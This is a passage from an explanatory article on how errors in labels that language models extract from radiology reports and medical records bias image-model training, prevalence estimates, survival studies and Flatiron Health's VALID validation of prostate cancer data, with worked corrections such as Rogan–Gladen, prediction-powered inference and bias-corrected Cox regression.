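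*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) measured the gap between extractor and report and the gap between report and image in the same set of about 1,000 X-ray studies. An extractor and radiologists reading the same reports agreed on which studies were abnormal with an F1 score of 0.83, while the reports and the images agreed with an F1 score of only 0.69. Newer extractors have narrowed the first gap, but reading the text more accurately can't narrow the second.

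Whether report labels or image labels are better depends on their purpose. For a cohort of patients with pneumonia, the report may be the better source because the radiologist who wrote it knew about the fever and cough. For training an image model, Oakden-Rayner argues that labels should describe what is visible, since the model's only input is the image. The choice of labels can also change which model appears best. For atelectasis, Fytas and colleagues ranked one group of models using report labels and again using image labels, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings.

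### Training the same model on better labels

*Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more accurate labels improve image models by training the same type of model on CheXpert X-rays with labels from three extractors. The CheXpert rules and their successor, a trained classifier called CheXbert, are designed to capture what the radiologist wrote. VisualCheXbert also reads only the report, but it was trained on an image model's output to predict which findings a radiologist would see on the X-ray.

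They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The reference standard was the majority vote of radiologists who looked at the images. The best average AUC was 0.83 with labels from the rules or from CheXbert, and 0.87 with labels from VisualCheXbert.

Narrowing the gap between reports and images thus brought an overall gain here, while reading the reports more accurately did not. The gain varied by finding. AUC rose from at most 0.77 to 0.84 for atelectasis and from at most 0.73 to 0.85 for enlarged cardiomediastinum, but the older labels did at least as well for pleural effusion.

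Extracting labels more accurately from reports with a newer extractor may slightly improve image models trained on CT scans. Li and colleagues trained an image model on Merlin, a public dataset of abdominal CT scans, once with its official labels and once with labels from ByteDance's language model Doubao. AUC was 0.858 with the official labels and 0.874 with the Doubao labels. They published no confidence interval for this comparison, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Yamagishi and colleagues leave the same experiment on the cleaned CT-RATE labels to future work.

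The Doubao labels also show that labels suitable for training can produce a poor cohort. A radiologist checked 565 of them, drawn from several types of sentence, including ones likely to cause errors. Of the 340 findings the radiologist considered present, Doubao marked 233 as present, 25 as absent and 82 as uncertain. Li and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90%, which excludes the uncertain labels. Those labels do little harm during training because the software skips them, but a team that selected only patients marked "present" would have found 69% of the cases in this sample.

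### Random errors fade, systematic errors stick

Suppose that *p* is the true chance that an image with a certain appearance shows the finding. The extractor wrongly labels a share α of the negative images as positive, and a share β of the positive images as negative. The share of such images with a positive label is then

*q* = (1 − β)*p* + α(1 − *p*) = α + (1 − α − β)*p*.

A model trained on these labels learns *q* rather than *p*. If α and β are the same for every image and add up to less than 1, *q* rises whenever *p* does, so with enough data the model still ranks the images correctly, although its probabilities are off. If α is 2% and β is 10%, for example, *q* runs from 2% for a clearly normal image to 90% for a clearly abnormal one.

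Random errors still weaken the signal by the factor 1 − α − β. Li and colleagues measured the effect by flipping labels at random before training. AUC fell from 0.856 with no labels flipped to 0.795 with 20% flipped and 0.529, barely better than guessing, with 40% flipped. At 40% the factor is only 0.2, and their dataset of about 25,000 scans was apparently too small for the model to learn from such a weak signal. When they flipped every label, AUC was 0.135, because the model had learned the findings about as well as before but ranked the images in reverse.

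Real extraction errors are seldom random, because an extractor tends to misread certain kinds of sentence, and those sentences describe certain kinds of image. In ChestX-ray14, images with air under the skin were evidently much more likely than others to be wrongly labelled as emphysema. A model trained on those labels learns to identify air under the skin as emphysema, and may rank such images above those of patients with the lung disease. Adding more data labelled the same way reinforces the error.

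The handling of uncertain labels is a common source of systematic error. AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.828 when Li and colleagues changed all uncertain labels to negative, and to 0.785 when they changed them to positive. Doubao, the language model that labelled the reports, had also used "uncertain" for findings that a report did not mention. Most of these were probably absent, so counting them as present created many more false labels.

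For chest X-rays, whether it helped to treat uncertain mentions as positive depended on the finding. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues with labels from the CheXpert rules, doing so raised the AUC for atelectasis from 0.70 to 0.75 but lowered it for enlarged cardiomediastinum from 0.69 to 0.30, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Combining datasets from several hospitals does not necessarily average such errors out. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to recognize which of four public datasets an X-ray came from. It correctly identified about 90% of the CheXpert images and nearly all of those from the other three, probably from differences in scanners, image processing and printed markers. If an extractor overcalls pneumonia in one hospital's reports, a model trained on the combined data could learn to recognize that hospital's images and overcall pneumonia only in them.

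## Calculations and simulations of what extraction errors do to results

A team that knows how often its extractor makes mistakes can correct a count of cases. Correcting a death rate or a comparison between groups is harder, because the result also depends on which patients the extractor gets wrong.

### Correcting a count of cases

In the hypothetical archive of 100,000 reports from the first section, 2% truly have the finding. The extractor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and it flags 3,760 reports, so the prevalence appears to be 3.76%. This observed prevalence *p*\* combines the true cases that the extractor finds with the non-cases that it flags by mistake:

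*p*\* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the true prevalence. Solving for *p* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*p* = (*p*\* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0176 ÷ 0.88 = 0.02, the true 2%. The team now knows that about 2,000 reports have the finding, but the formula doesn't show which ones, so the cohort still contains 1,960 reports without the finding and lacks 200 that have it.

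For a rare finding, the corrected prevalence depends heavily on the specificity. If the team estimated a specificity of 98% from 500 reports without the finding, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 96.8% to 99.2%, and the corrected prevalence from about 0.6% to 3.4%. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Using 85% instead of 90% changes the corrected prevalence only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

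If the team used a specificity of 96%, the formula would give a negative prevalence, because false positives alone would exceed the number of reports flagged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, sets negative results to zero. To get a confidence interval, it redraws the data, the sensitivity and the specificity at random 10,000 times and applies the formula each time.

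The problem gets worse as the finding gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of online posts are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged posts wrong. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police crash reports, avoids this by applying the correction only to a subset of reports where apparent cases are about a thousand times as common. A hospital team could do the same with CT scans ordered to look for an embolism, though the count would miss emboli found on other scans.

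The correction also assumes that the extractor makes errors at the same rates in the archive as it did in the test. If the team used a specificity of 99% from another hospital's study when its own was 98%, the corrected prevalence would be 3.1%.

### Mortality in a cohort with both kinds of error

Suppose the team wants to know how many patients with the finding die, and each report belongs to a different patient. Of the 2,000 patients who truly have the finding, half have severe disease, with a mortality of 20%, and half have mild disease, with a mortality of 5%. The extractor finds 98% of the severe cases and 82% of the mild ones, so it still finds 90% overall. Mortality among the false positives is 2%.

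| Group | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true cases | 2,000 | 250 | 12.5% |
| Severe cases found | 980 | 196 | 20% |
| Mild cases found | 820 | 41 | 5% |
| All true cases found | 1,800 | 237 | 13.2% |
| False positives | 1,960 | 39 | 2% |
| Extracted cohort | 3,760 | 276 | 7.3% |

Missing 200 patients raises the apparent mortality slightly, because 180 of them have mild disease. The false positives then lower it by almost six percentage points, because they add nearly 2,000 people who don't have the disease. The cohort also contains 276 deaths, although only 250 patients with the disease died, so the team would overestimate the number of deaths and underestimate the death rate.

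If the team reviewed the charts of the 3,760 flagged patients and removed the false positives, it would get a death rate of 13.2%, close to the true figure. If it recovered all 200 missed patients but kept the false positives, the rate would still be 7.3% (289 deaths among 3,960 patients).

When false positives are few, missed cases cause more of the error. With a specificity of 99.98%, the cohort would contain only about 20 false positives and have a mortality of 13.0%, and almost all of the remaining error would come from the missed mild cases.

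Misses bias the death rate only if the missed patients differ from the ones the extractor finds. If it found 90% of both the severe and the mild cases, mortality among the true cases found would stay at 12.5%, and the misses would only make the cohort smaller. If it found 82% of the severe cases and 98% of the mild ones, mortality would be 11.8%. Extractors probably miss mild disease more often than severe disease.

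### Random errors weaken a comparison

In studies that compare groups, the simplest case is non-differential error, in which the extractor's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group. This error usually makes a real difference look smaller than it is, an effect called attenuation. The amount of attenuation depends on whether the extracted value is the study's outcome or defines the groups.

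Take the outcome first. If 4% of patients at one hospital and 2% at another truly have the finding, the same extractor would report 5.52% and 3.76%. The false positives affect both hospitals almost equally, so they largely cancel when the team subtracts one figure from the other. As *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives for a drug discovery model, the difference shrinks by the factor

sensitivity + specificity − 1,

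which is 0.88 here. The gap of 2 percentage points becomes 1.76. The ratio suffers more, because false positives inflate both of its terms: the first hospital seems to have 1.47 times as many cases as the second, not twice as many.

Attenuation is much stronger when the extracted value defines the groups, as when a team compares deaths among flagged and unflagged patients. Each group is then a mixture of people with and without the disease, and the difference in their mortality shrinks by the factor

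positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1,

where the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who truly don't have the finding. With a positive predictive value of 47.9% and a negative predictive value of 99.8%, the factor is only 0.48. If the disease truly raises mortality from 2% to 12.5%, a difference of 10.5 points, the study would find a difference of about 5 points even if the extractor missed severe and mild cases equally often. The same extractor therefore loses 12% of a difference in one study and 52% in the other.

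Random errors in a variable that the team adjusts for can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose smokers are more likely than other patients to receive a drug, and the extractor misses half of the smokers. Adjusting for the extracted smoking status accounts for only part of the harm from smoking, so the drug looks more harmful than it is.

A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

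### Differential errors can push a result either way

When error rates differ between groups, the extractor can make the groups look different when they aren't. Suppose that 2% of patients at each of two hospitals have the finding and the extractor's sensitivity is 90% at both, but radiologists at the second hospital hedge more, which lowers the extractor's specificity there from 98% to 97%. The extractor would report the finding in 3.76% of patients at the first hospital and 4.74% at the second, so it would appear 26% more common at the second.

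A difference in specificity between hospitals can also hide a real difference in rates. If the true rates are 3% at the first hospital and 2% at the second, and specificity is 99% at the first and 98% at the second, the extractor would report 3.67% and 3.76%. The first hospital would appear to have a slightly lower rate, although its true rate is 1.5 times as high.

Some real extractors make more errors in one patient group than in another. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a test of four older tools, including the CheXpert rules and ChatGPT-4. The tools labeled chest X-ray reports with 82.9% to 94.3% accuracy but did poorly on patients over 80. Researchers studying how a lung disease becomes more common with age could mistake part of this accuracy gap for an effect of aging.

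Software failures can have a similar effect. In *Large-Scale Large Language Model (LLM)-Assisted Report Mining for Elbow Tendon Co-occurrence Epidemiology*, a study of how often two tendon problems occur together, 136 reports (1.3%) could not be parsed, and the researchers counted them as negative for both problems. They note that this could make both look rarer. It would also make them look slightly more closely linked, because it adds patients who appear to have neither. Excluding these reports avoids both effects if their patients resemble the others.

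### A more accurate extractor can give a worse answer

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of 10,000 patients to find out whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than an older one. An extractor read the patients' notes and recorded whether each patient had a side effect, such as a rash. They set the new drug's true effect to 1.0 on the log-odds scale, so it multiplies the odds of a side effect by 2.7. They repeated the analysis with three imaginary extractors.

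| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The least accurate extractor gave the estimate closest to the drug's true effect. Its random errors weakened the estimated effect, as expected. The other two extractors were almost equally accurate, but one made the new drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. Comparing their accuracy would not have revealed these biases.

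Yang and Wang chose these error rates for illustration, and a gap as wide as 1% versus 25% is probably rare. Smaller gaps could easily arise, for instance if doctors describe suspected reactions to an unfamiliar drug more tentatively.

A model of this kind gives an unbiased estimate only if the errors average zero for every combination of the other variables. For a yes/no outcome, false positives and false negatives must be equally numerous among the patients on each drug, and at each length of hospital stay if the model adjusts for that. Random errors usually fail this condition too, because when an outcome is rare, far more patients can be false positives than false negatives.

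Yang and Wang also tested real language models, though not on medical text. They had eight models score pupils' essays from a randomized trial of a literacy program. The estimated effect of the program was 0.44 with human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. Scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but gave only a modest effect. Scores from Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the largest effect.

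### When the usual check passes

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a case where the usual review of flagged records would have missed a serious bias. A small language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay.

The model labeled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, and most of these apparent mistakes turned out to be remote jobs. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar ones it found. This was because it tended to catch short postings with "remote" near the top and overlook a single mention in a long posting, and longer postings were for better-paid jobs. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than others with the model's labels, and about 15% more after correction.

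About two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. Most of the bias disappeared when Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose the missed jobs at random. Removing the false positives had no effect. Farahat also drew 200 new samples from the data, and in every one the uncorrected 95% confidence interval excluded the corrected value.

An extractor for medical records could go wrong in the same way. Sicker patients tend to have longer records, so a model that overlooks diagnoses mentioned only once in a long record would miss many of the sickest patients. A chart review would confirm the diagnoses of the flagged patients, but their mortality would be lower than that of all patients with the diagnosis.

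This result is the opposite of the mortality example, where false positives caused most of the bias. Farahat shows mathematically when each happens. If errors are random and the condition is rare, false positives cause most of the bias. Misses can cause more if the missed patients' outcomes differ from those of the patients found by at least about half the effect under study, and there are at least about as many misses as false positives. The mortality example has almost ten false positives for each miss. A team can't tell which situation it is in without reading some of the records that the extractor rejected.

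### Testing imaging AI against extracted labels

The cheapest way for a hospital to measure how well an image model performs on its own patients is to compare the model's output with labels that a language model extracts from the radiologists' reports. Chavoshi and colleagues (preprint 2025; *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* 2026) simulated how errors in those labels affect the measured performance. They generated 10,000 cases at several levels of prevalence, varied the sensitivity and specificity of both the labels and the image model between 90% and 100%, and ran 5,000 trials for each combination.

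At 10% prevalence, 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have the disease. If the labels have perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity, they mark those 1,000 as positive along with 900 healthy patients. A perfect image model flags only the 1,000, so its apparent sensitivity is 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53%. The preprint's abstract gives the labels' specificity as 95%, but its body gives 90%, which fits the arithmetic. At 95%, the labels would wrongly mark only 450 healthy patients as positive, and the apparent sensitivity would be 69%.

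At 90% prevalence, by contrast, if labels miss 10% of the cases in a group of 10,000 patients, they mark 900 sick patients as healthy, along with the 1,000 who are healthy. A perfect model would then appear to have a specificity of 53%. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore recommend writing prompts that favor specificity for rare findings and sensitivity for common ones.

Their range of 90% to 100% is realistic. When Yamagishi and colleagues checked 100 CT-RATE reports, the dataset's original labels had an average sensitivity of 96.3% and specificity of 97.7%, while GPT-5.4 reached 94.4% and 98.8%. For a finding with 5% prevalence, a perfect image model would appear to have a sensitivity of 69% against labels as accurate as the original ones and 81% against labels as accurate as GPT-5.4's. But the confidence interval for the original labels' specificity runs from 95.6% to 99.8%, so the 69% could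 be anywhere from 54% to 96%.

The simulated trials also assume that the labels and the image model make their mistakes independently, and this assumption matters a great deal. For example, an image model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% might be tested at 10% prevalence against the labels with 90% specificity. Among 10,000 patients, it would find 900 of the 1,000 who are sick and wrongly flag 900 of the 9,000 who are healthy.

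- If the two sets of mistakes are independent, about 90 healthy patients have both a wrong label and a wrong flag, and the model's apparent sensitivity is 52%.
- If the model wrongly flags exactly the same 900 patients as the labels, its apparent sensitivity is 95%, higher than its true sensitivity.

Some overlap is likely when a developer trained the image model on labels from a similar extractor. Chavoshi and colleagues calculate best and worst cases that allow for such overlap, but no simulation can determine its extent in a particular hospital. To measure it, the hospital would need radiologists to read some of the images.

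### Corrections that use a hand-checked sample

A team can correct many kinds of result if people check a random sample of its records. The main method, prediction-powered inference, comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues. It starts with the answer from the hand-checked sample and adjusts it with what the extractor found in all the other records. For a prevalence, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a later version of the formula, called PPI++:

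estimate = true share in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the whole archive − share flagged in the sample).

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random reports from the archive of 100,000 and find 24 true cases (2.4%), while the extractor flags 41 of the same reports (4.1%). The extractor flags only 3.76% of the whole archive, so the sample probably contains more cases than average by chance, and the formula lowers the estimate. It multiplies the difference between the two flag rates by a number λ, which is 0 if the team ignores the extractor and 1 if it applies the full difference. Here a λ of about 0.48 gives the most precise estimate, which is 2.4% + 0.48 × (3.76% − 4.1%), or about 2.24%.

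Using the extractor improves precision moderately. It reduces the 95% margin of error for 1,000 hand-checked reports from about 0.87 percentage points to 0.66, which would take about 1,700 hand-checked reports without the extractor. Setting λ to 1 would make the estimate slightly less precise than ignoring the extractor, because this extractor makes more errors than there are true cases.

This method measures the difference between the extracted and true values directly, so it remains valid even when errors depend on the outcome. The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the extractor's error rates are the same in every group. However, this method requires the checked records to come from the population under study, while Rogan–Gladen can use error rates from another dataset if the rates are the same in both populations.

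The team can reduce the margin of error to about 0.4 points by reading 500 flagged and 500 unflagged reports, instead of 1,000 at random, and weighting the results by the size of each group. This margin is rough, because the 500 unflagged reports would contain only about one missed case.

Farahat divided the job postings into groups by how likely the model was to flag them, given the other data, and had readers check both flagged and unflagged postings in each group. One unflagged posting in the sample could represent 300 others, so a single reading mistake could noticeably change the result. The readers could not see the salaries. When one reader coded the postings with the salaries visible, the relationship between the answers and pay was about three times as steep, although the data were too few to be sure of the difference. Reviewers of medical records should likewise not know whether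 a patient died when they decide whether the patient had the disease.

Such corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a language model that flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police incident logs. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers had found lowered the estimate to 5.0% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.5%). The adjustment raised the estimated share of logs with strong evidence of mental illness, which had been 12.1%.

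### Correcting a survival study without the original records

Researchers who buy extracted data from a company usually can't check a sample, because they receive only the extracted values and some accuracy figures. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, proposes a correction for this situation in the Cox model, the standard way to study how long patients survive. The model estimates a coefficient β for each characteristic, such as age or a diagnosis. The hazard ratio, *e*^β, is the factor by which the characteristic multiplies a patient's risk of dying at any given moment.

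The correction has three steps:

1. The company takes a validation sample for which it has both true and extracted values. It fits a linear regression of each true value on all the extracted ones and puts the slopes in a table, the matrix **B**.
2. The researcher fits an ordinary Cox model to the extracted data and gets the uncorrected coefficients β\*.
3. The researcher calculates the corrected coefficients as β = (**B**ᵀ)⁻¹β\*.

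With a single characteristic, **B** is one number, the slope, and the correction divides the uncorrected coefficient by it. If the slope is 0.8 and the uncorrected hazard ratio is 1.5, the uncorrected coefficient is ln 1.5 = 0.405, the corrected one is 0.405 ÷ 0.8 = 0.507, and the corrected hazard ratio is 1.66. For a yes/no characteristic, the slope equals the positive predictive value plus the negative predictive value minus 1, the same factor that weakens a comparison between flagged and unflagged patients. The slope therefore depends on prevalence, so the validation sample has to resemble the patients in the study.

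When there are several characteristics, **B** also captures errors that occur together, for instance if the extractor tends to overestimate the age of treated patients. The accuracy figures that companies usually publish for each variable don't contain this information. This is one of Sondhi's objections to VALID, a framework for checking extracted cancer data.

The method relies on several assumptions:

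- The Cox model is correct for the true data, and patients leave the study for reasons unrelated to their survival, once the model accounts for their characteristics.
- The extraction errors are unrelated to survival among patients with the same true characteristics.
- The average true value rises or falls in a straight line with the extracted values.
- The dates and events, such as deaths, are correct.

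Even then the correction is approximate, because the extracted values leave some uncertainty about the true ones, and this uncertainty changes as the patients at highest risk die. The remaining error is small only if the extraction is accurate.

Sondhi tested the method on 500 simulated studies, each with 1,500 patients and a validation sample of 300. The errors in the four characteristics were related to each other. The last two columns of the table show how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true coefficient.

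| Characteristic | True coefficient | Average uncorrected | Average corrected | Interval correct, uncorrected | Interval correct, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| Numeric 2 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.38 | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Yes/no 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 3.8% | 94.4% |
| Yes/no 2 | −0.35 | −0.23 | −0.34 | 50.0% | 95.2% |

The correction removed most of the bias, but it slightly worsened the estimate for the second numeric characteristic, which had been almost right by chance. The corrected intervals account for uncertainty in **B**. When Sondhi treated **B** as exactly known, the intervals were too narrow and contained the true value only 82% to 92% of the time.

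The method is weaker for yes/no variables, which include most diagnoses. The average true value of such a variable is a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, but a straight line can go outside that range. This isn't a problem for a single yes/no variable, because a line can always pass through two points, but the line may fit badly in a model with other variables. In a second simulation, the extractor got 20% of the yes/no values wrong, and its error rate depended on the patient's other characteristics. Even when this dependence was mild, the corrected intervals for the yes/no variables contained the true value only about 88% of the time. Companies can check how well the line fits their validation data, and could supply more detailed tables if it fits badly.

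Errors in extracted outcomes need a different correction. If the extractor misses deaths or relapses at the same rate in all patients throughout the study, the estimates become less precise but not biased. Recording events that did not happen biases the coefficients toward zero. Wrong dates, a frequent extraction error, can also bias them by changing the recorded order of deaths.

Sondhi's method also does not cover studies that select patients by an extracted diagnosis. The selected group includes false positives and lacks the patients the extraction missed, and adjusting the coefficients of a model fitted to that group does not change who is in it. To correct the 7.3% mortality in the earlier example, the team would have to review the charts of the flagged patients and of a random sample of the rest.

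## Repeating a study with extracted data, and what regulators ask for

A replication test is the most direct way to find out whether extraction errors matter. A team runs the same analysis on data that software extracted and on data that trained readers abstracted, or copied from the records by hand. If median survival is 25 months in both analyses, the extraction errors probably had little effect on that result.

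The test is easiest to interpret when the extracted and human-abstracted data describe the same patients, because any difference in the results then comes from the data. If the human-abstracted cohort contains other patients, chance and differences between the patients also affect the comparison, and can hide an extraction error or look like one. Even a perfect match shows only that the software's output agrees with that of the human readers, who also make mistakes when reading whole records.

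### Three checks in one framework

The American data company Flatiron Health has made replication part of a three-part framework called VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data). Estevez, Singh and colleagues described the framework in a 2025 preprint, *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, and a journal version followed in March 2026.

To measure accuracy for each variable, Flatiron has two people abstract the same records. It uses one person's answers as the reference standard and scores both the model and the other person against them. Aaron Cohen, who leads oncology research at the company, said it does this because a test that assumes the human is always right can't reveal cases where the model was right and the human wrong (Borfitz, 2025, *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*).

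The result is a gap, such as "two points below a human abstractor". This allows for variables that are hard for everyone, but it doesn't show how many values are wrong. A model two points below the abstractor scores 93% if the abstractor scores 95%, but only 73% if the abstractor scores 75%.

Automatic checks search the dataset for impossible or inconsistent values, such as a treatment dated after the patient's death. Cohen (2025) notes in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that a date only a few days off can put events in the wrong order, even in a variable with a high accuracy score.

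In its replication checks, Flatiron compares results from the extracted data with results from human-abstracted data or an outside source, such as a cancer registry. An earlier Flatiron paper, *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data*, tested machine-learning extraction this way.

The framework also calls for separate accuracy figures by demographic group. When Flatiron did this for breast cancer diagnoses, the model found a larger share of the true cases in Black patients than in White patients, and a smaller share in patients aged 75 and over than in younger ones. Borfitz describes the differences as slight. Cohen suggested that some older patients spend the winter in Florida and see another doctor there, which leaves gaps in their records at home.

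### Cancer progression in 14 diseases

Cancer progression is hard to extract because doctors seldom record it in a fixed place and the notes contain many other dates. In *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (2025), Cohen, Krismer, Magee and their colleagues used a version of Anthropic's Claude to find progression events and their dates in the records of patients with 14 types of cancer. They then estimated progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer progresses or the patient dies.

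Flatiron Health (2025) reported that the estimates from the model's data and the human-abstracted data were "nearly identical" and that the F1 scores were similar. The company's announcement gives no figures for either, so readers can't judge how large the differences were.

The model did less well on endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. It had trouble distinguishing the tests that first establish advanced disease from early signs of progression. These errors matter a great deal for progression-free survival, which counts only the first event. If the model mistakes a scan from the initial workup for progression, that patient's progression-free time is recorded as close to zero.

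Flatiron counts a progression only if a clinician who treats the patient confirms it, so a radiologist's report alone isn't enough. This rule may make the task easier than in the Basel study by Passweg and colleagues, where the models had to judge progression from imaging reports and raised many false alarms. It also means the data record when a doctor wrote that the cancer had progressed, which can be later than when the progression appeared on a scan.

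Cohen told Borfitz that human abstractors and the model tended to have trouble with the same cases. This is unsurprising, since Flatiron based the model's instructions on the rules it had developed for its abstractors. But this overlap weakens the replication test, because comparing the two sets of results won't reveal a mistake that both make the same way.

### Two prostate cancer datasets

The most detailed published results concern prostate cancer. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied VALID to data from 373,524 American patients. *Extending the Validation of Accuracy ... Framework Globally* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) applied it to data from 13,901 British patients. In both studies, language models selected the patients and extracted their data.

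For the American data, two people abstracted test sets of 349 to 500 patients. The model's F1 score was about 2.1 points below the abstractors' for both the first diagnosis and the metastatic diagnosis, including their dates, and 0.5 points below for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. In Britain, with 587 test patients, the gaps were at most 2.6 points for the date of first diagnosis and 2.3 for the date of metastatic diagnosis. The British team counted a date as correct if it was within 30 days. That margin is reasonable for measuring survival over years but could matter in a study of early side effects.

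The automatic checks gave mixed results. British surgeons had removed the prostate in 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later. This difference was expected because surgery rarely cures cancer that has spread.

The share of patients who received more than one course of drug treatment while their metastatic cancer still responded to hormone treatment was 3.3 percentage points higher in the American data than in the abstracted dataset. Most patients should need a second course only after the cancer becomes resistant, so the model may have missed or misdated the start of resistance in some of them. Magee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Customization of a Large Language Model Approach to Capture PSA and Imaging*, counted about 72,000 patients in the same database who had started treatment at this stage. In a group that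 size, 3.3 percentage points would be about 2,400 people.

For the replication, both teams compared survival among patients treated for metastatic cancer that had become resistant to hormone treatment. The table lists median survival in months, with 95% confidence intervals. The British figures measure survival from the diagnosis of metastatic disease, not from the start of the listed treatment.

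| Patients | Model-extracted data | Human-abstracted data |
|---|---|---|
| US, hormone-blocking drug (ARPI) as first treatment | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| US, PARP inhibitor as second treatment | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |
| UK, hormone-blocking drug (ARPI) | 44.8 (41.5–47.8) | 42.3 (38.7–47.8) |
| UK, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 (33.3–42.0) | 37.0 (33.1–44.6) |

In *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research*, a Flatiron post for researchers and drug companies, Hankinson (2026) calls the American results "clinically interchangeable". The 0.9-month difference in the first row is small for most purposes, but it probably isn't due to chance. If the two cohorts were separate random samples, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, and any overlap would make it even less likely. The abstracted cohort may contain somewhat different patients, or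 the model may have included some patients by mistake.

Median survival is a rather insensitive test of whether a cohort contains the right patients. Suppose the true median is 24.4 months, but 5% of the model's cohort have milder disease with a median of 60 months. If the risk of death is constant within each group, the median for the whole cohort would be about 25.3 months, less than a month above the true value.

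The closest matches in the table are less precise than they look. The medians for PARP inhibitors differ by only 0.1 months, but if the cohorts were separate samples, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.3 months. For taxanes in Britain, it would be about seven months. The data are compatible with either no difference or one large enough to matter to patients.

Lhoste and colleagues also compared their data with the national cancer registry, which doesn't depend on Flatiron's abstractors or their rules. For stage III cancer, one-year survival was 98.9% in the extracted data and 97.7% in the registry; for stage IV, it was 85.4% and 84.3%. In 2021, 18.6% of patients in the extracted data had metastatic cancer at diagnosis, compared with 16.4% in the registry. The hospitals in Flatiron's network may treat more advanced cases than the country as a whole, so this gap isn't necessarily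 an extraction error.

Magee and colleagues used a weaker check on a new way of recording progression that adds rises in PSA, a blood protein used to monitor prostate cancer. A change of treatment or death followed 41% to 57% of first progressions documented by a clinician, but only 23% to 33% of those based on PSA alone. Progression-free survival was also shorter in patients with liver metastases than in those with metastases only in bone. Doctors would expect both patterns, but even an extractor that makes many errors could reproduce them, so this check can't replace comparing the extracted events with a human reader's record of the same events.

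### The same scores and the same curve, but a different answer

Sondhi, a statistician at Northwell Health, calls VALID the most complete specification of its kind but argues that it can't show whether an estimated effect is right. Two extractors with the same sensitivity, positive predictive value and F1 score can bias a study differently, and even when survival curves match, the results may be wrong after researchers adjust for other characteristics.

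An example shows both problems. Suppose 500 patients take a new drug and 500 take an old one, and each group has 200 frail patients and 300 fit ones. On either drug, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the fit ones die within a year, so neither drug is better. Two extractors each mislabel 80 of the 400 frail patients as fit and make no other errors.

| | Frail patients missed, new drug | Frail patients missed, old drug | Mortality among those labeled fit, new drug | Mortality among those labeled fit, old drug |
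|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor A | 40 | 40 | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Extractor B | 80 | 0 | 28.4% | 20.0% |

Both extractors have a sensitivity of 80%, a positive predictive value of 100% and an F1 score of 0.89. Overall mortality is 36% on each drug, and the survival curves are correct because they don't depend on which patients are labeled frail. But a team that used extractor B and compared patients labeled as equally fit would conclude that the new drug increases mortality. Extractor B's errors could arise if doctors wrote shorter notes about patients on the new drug.

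Flatiron does not appear to have replied to Sondhi's July 2026 paper. Cohen had already accepted part of the argument in 2025, writing that small errors could accumulate across variables and bias a study, and that accuracy could differ between drugs or patient groups even when the average was good. Cohen proposed addressing these problems with the third part of VALID, which should test the specific uses and patient groups that a researcher cares about.

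That would answer the objection if the replication used the same adjusted analysis as the planned study, but the published results for progression and for the two prostate datasets are survival estimates and percentages, not adjusted comparisons between treatments. Sondhi also points out that only the company holds both versions of the data, so a customer with a different question can't run the test or assume that an earlier success applies to that question.

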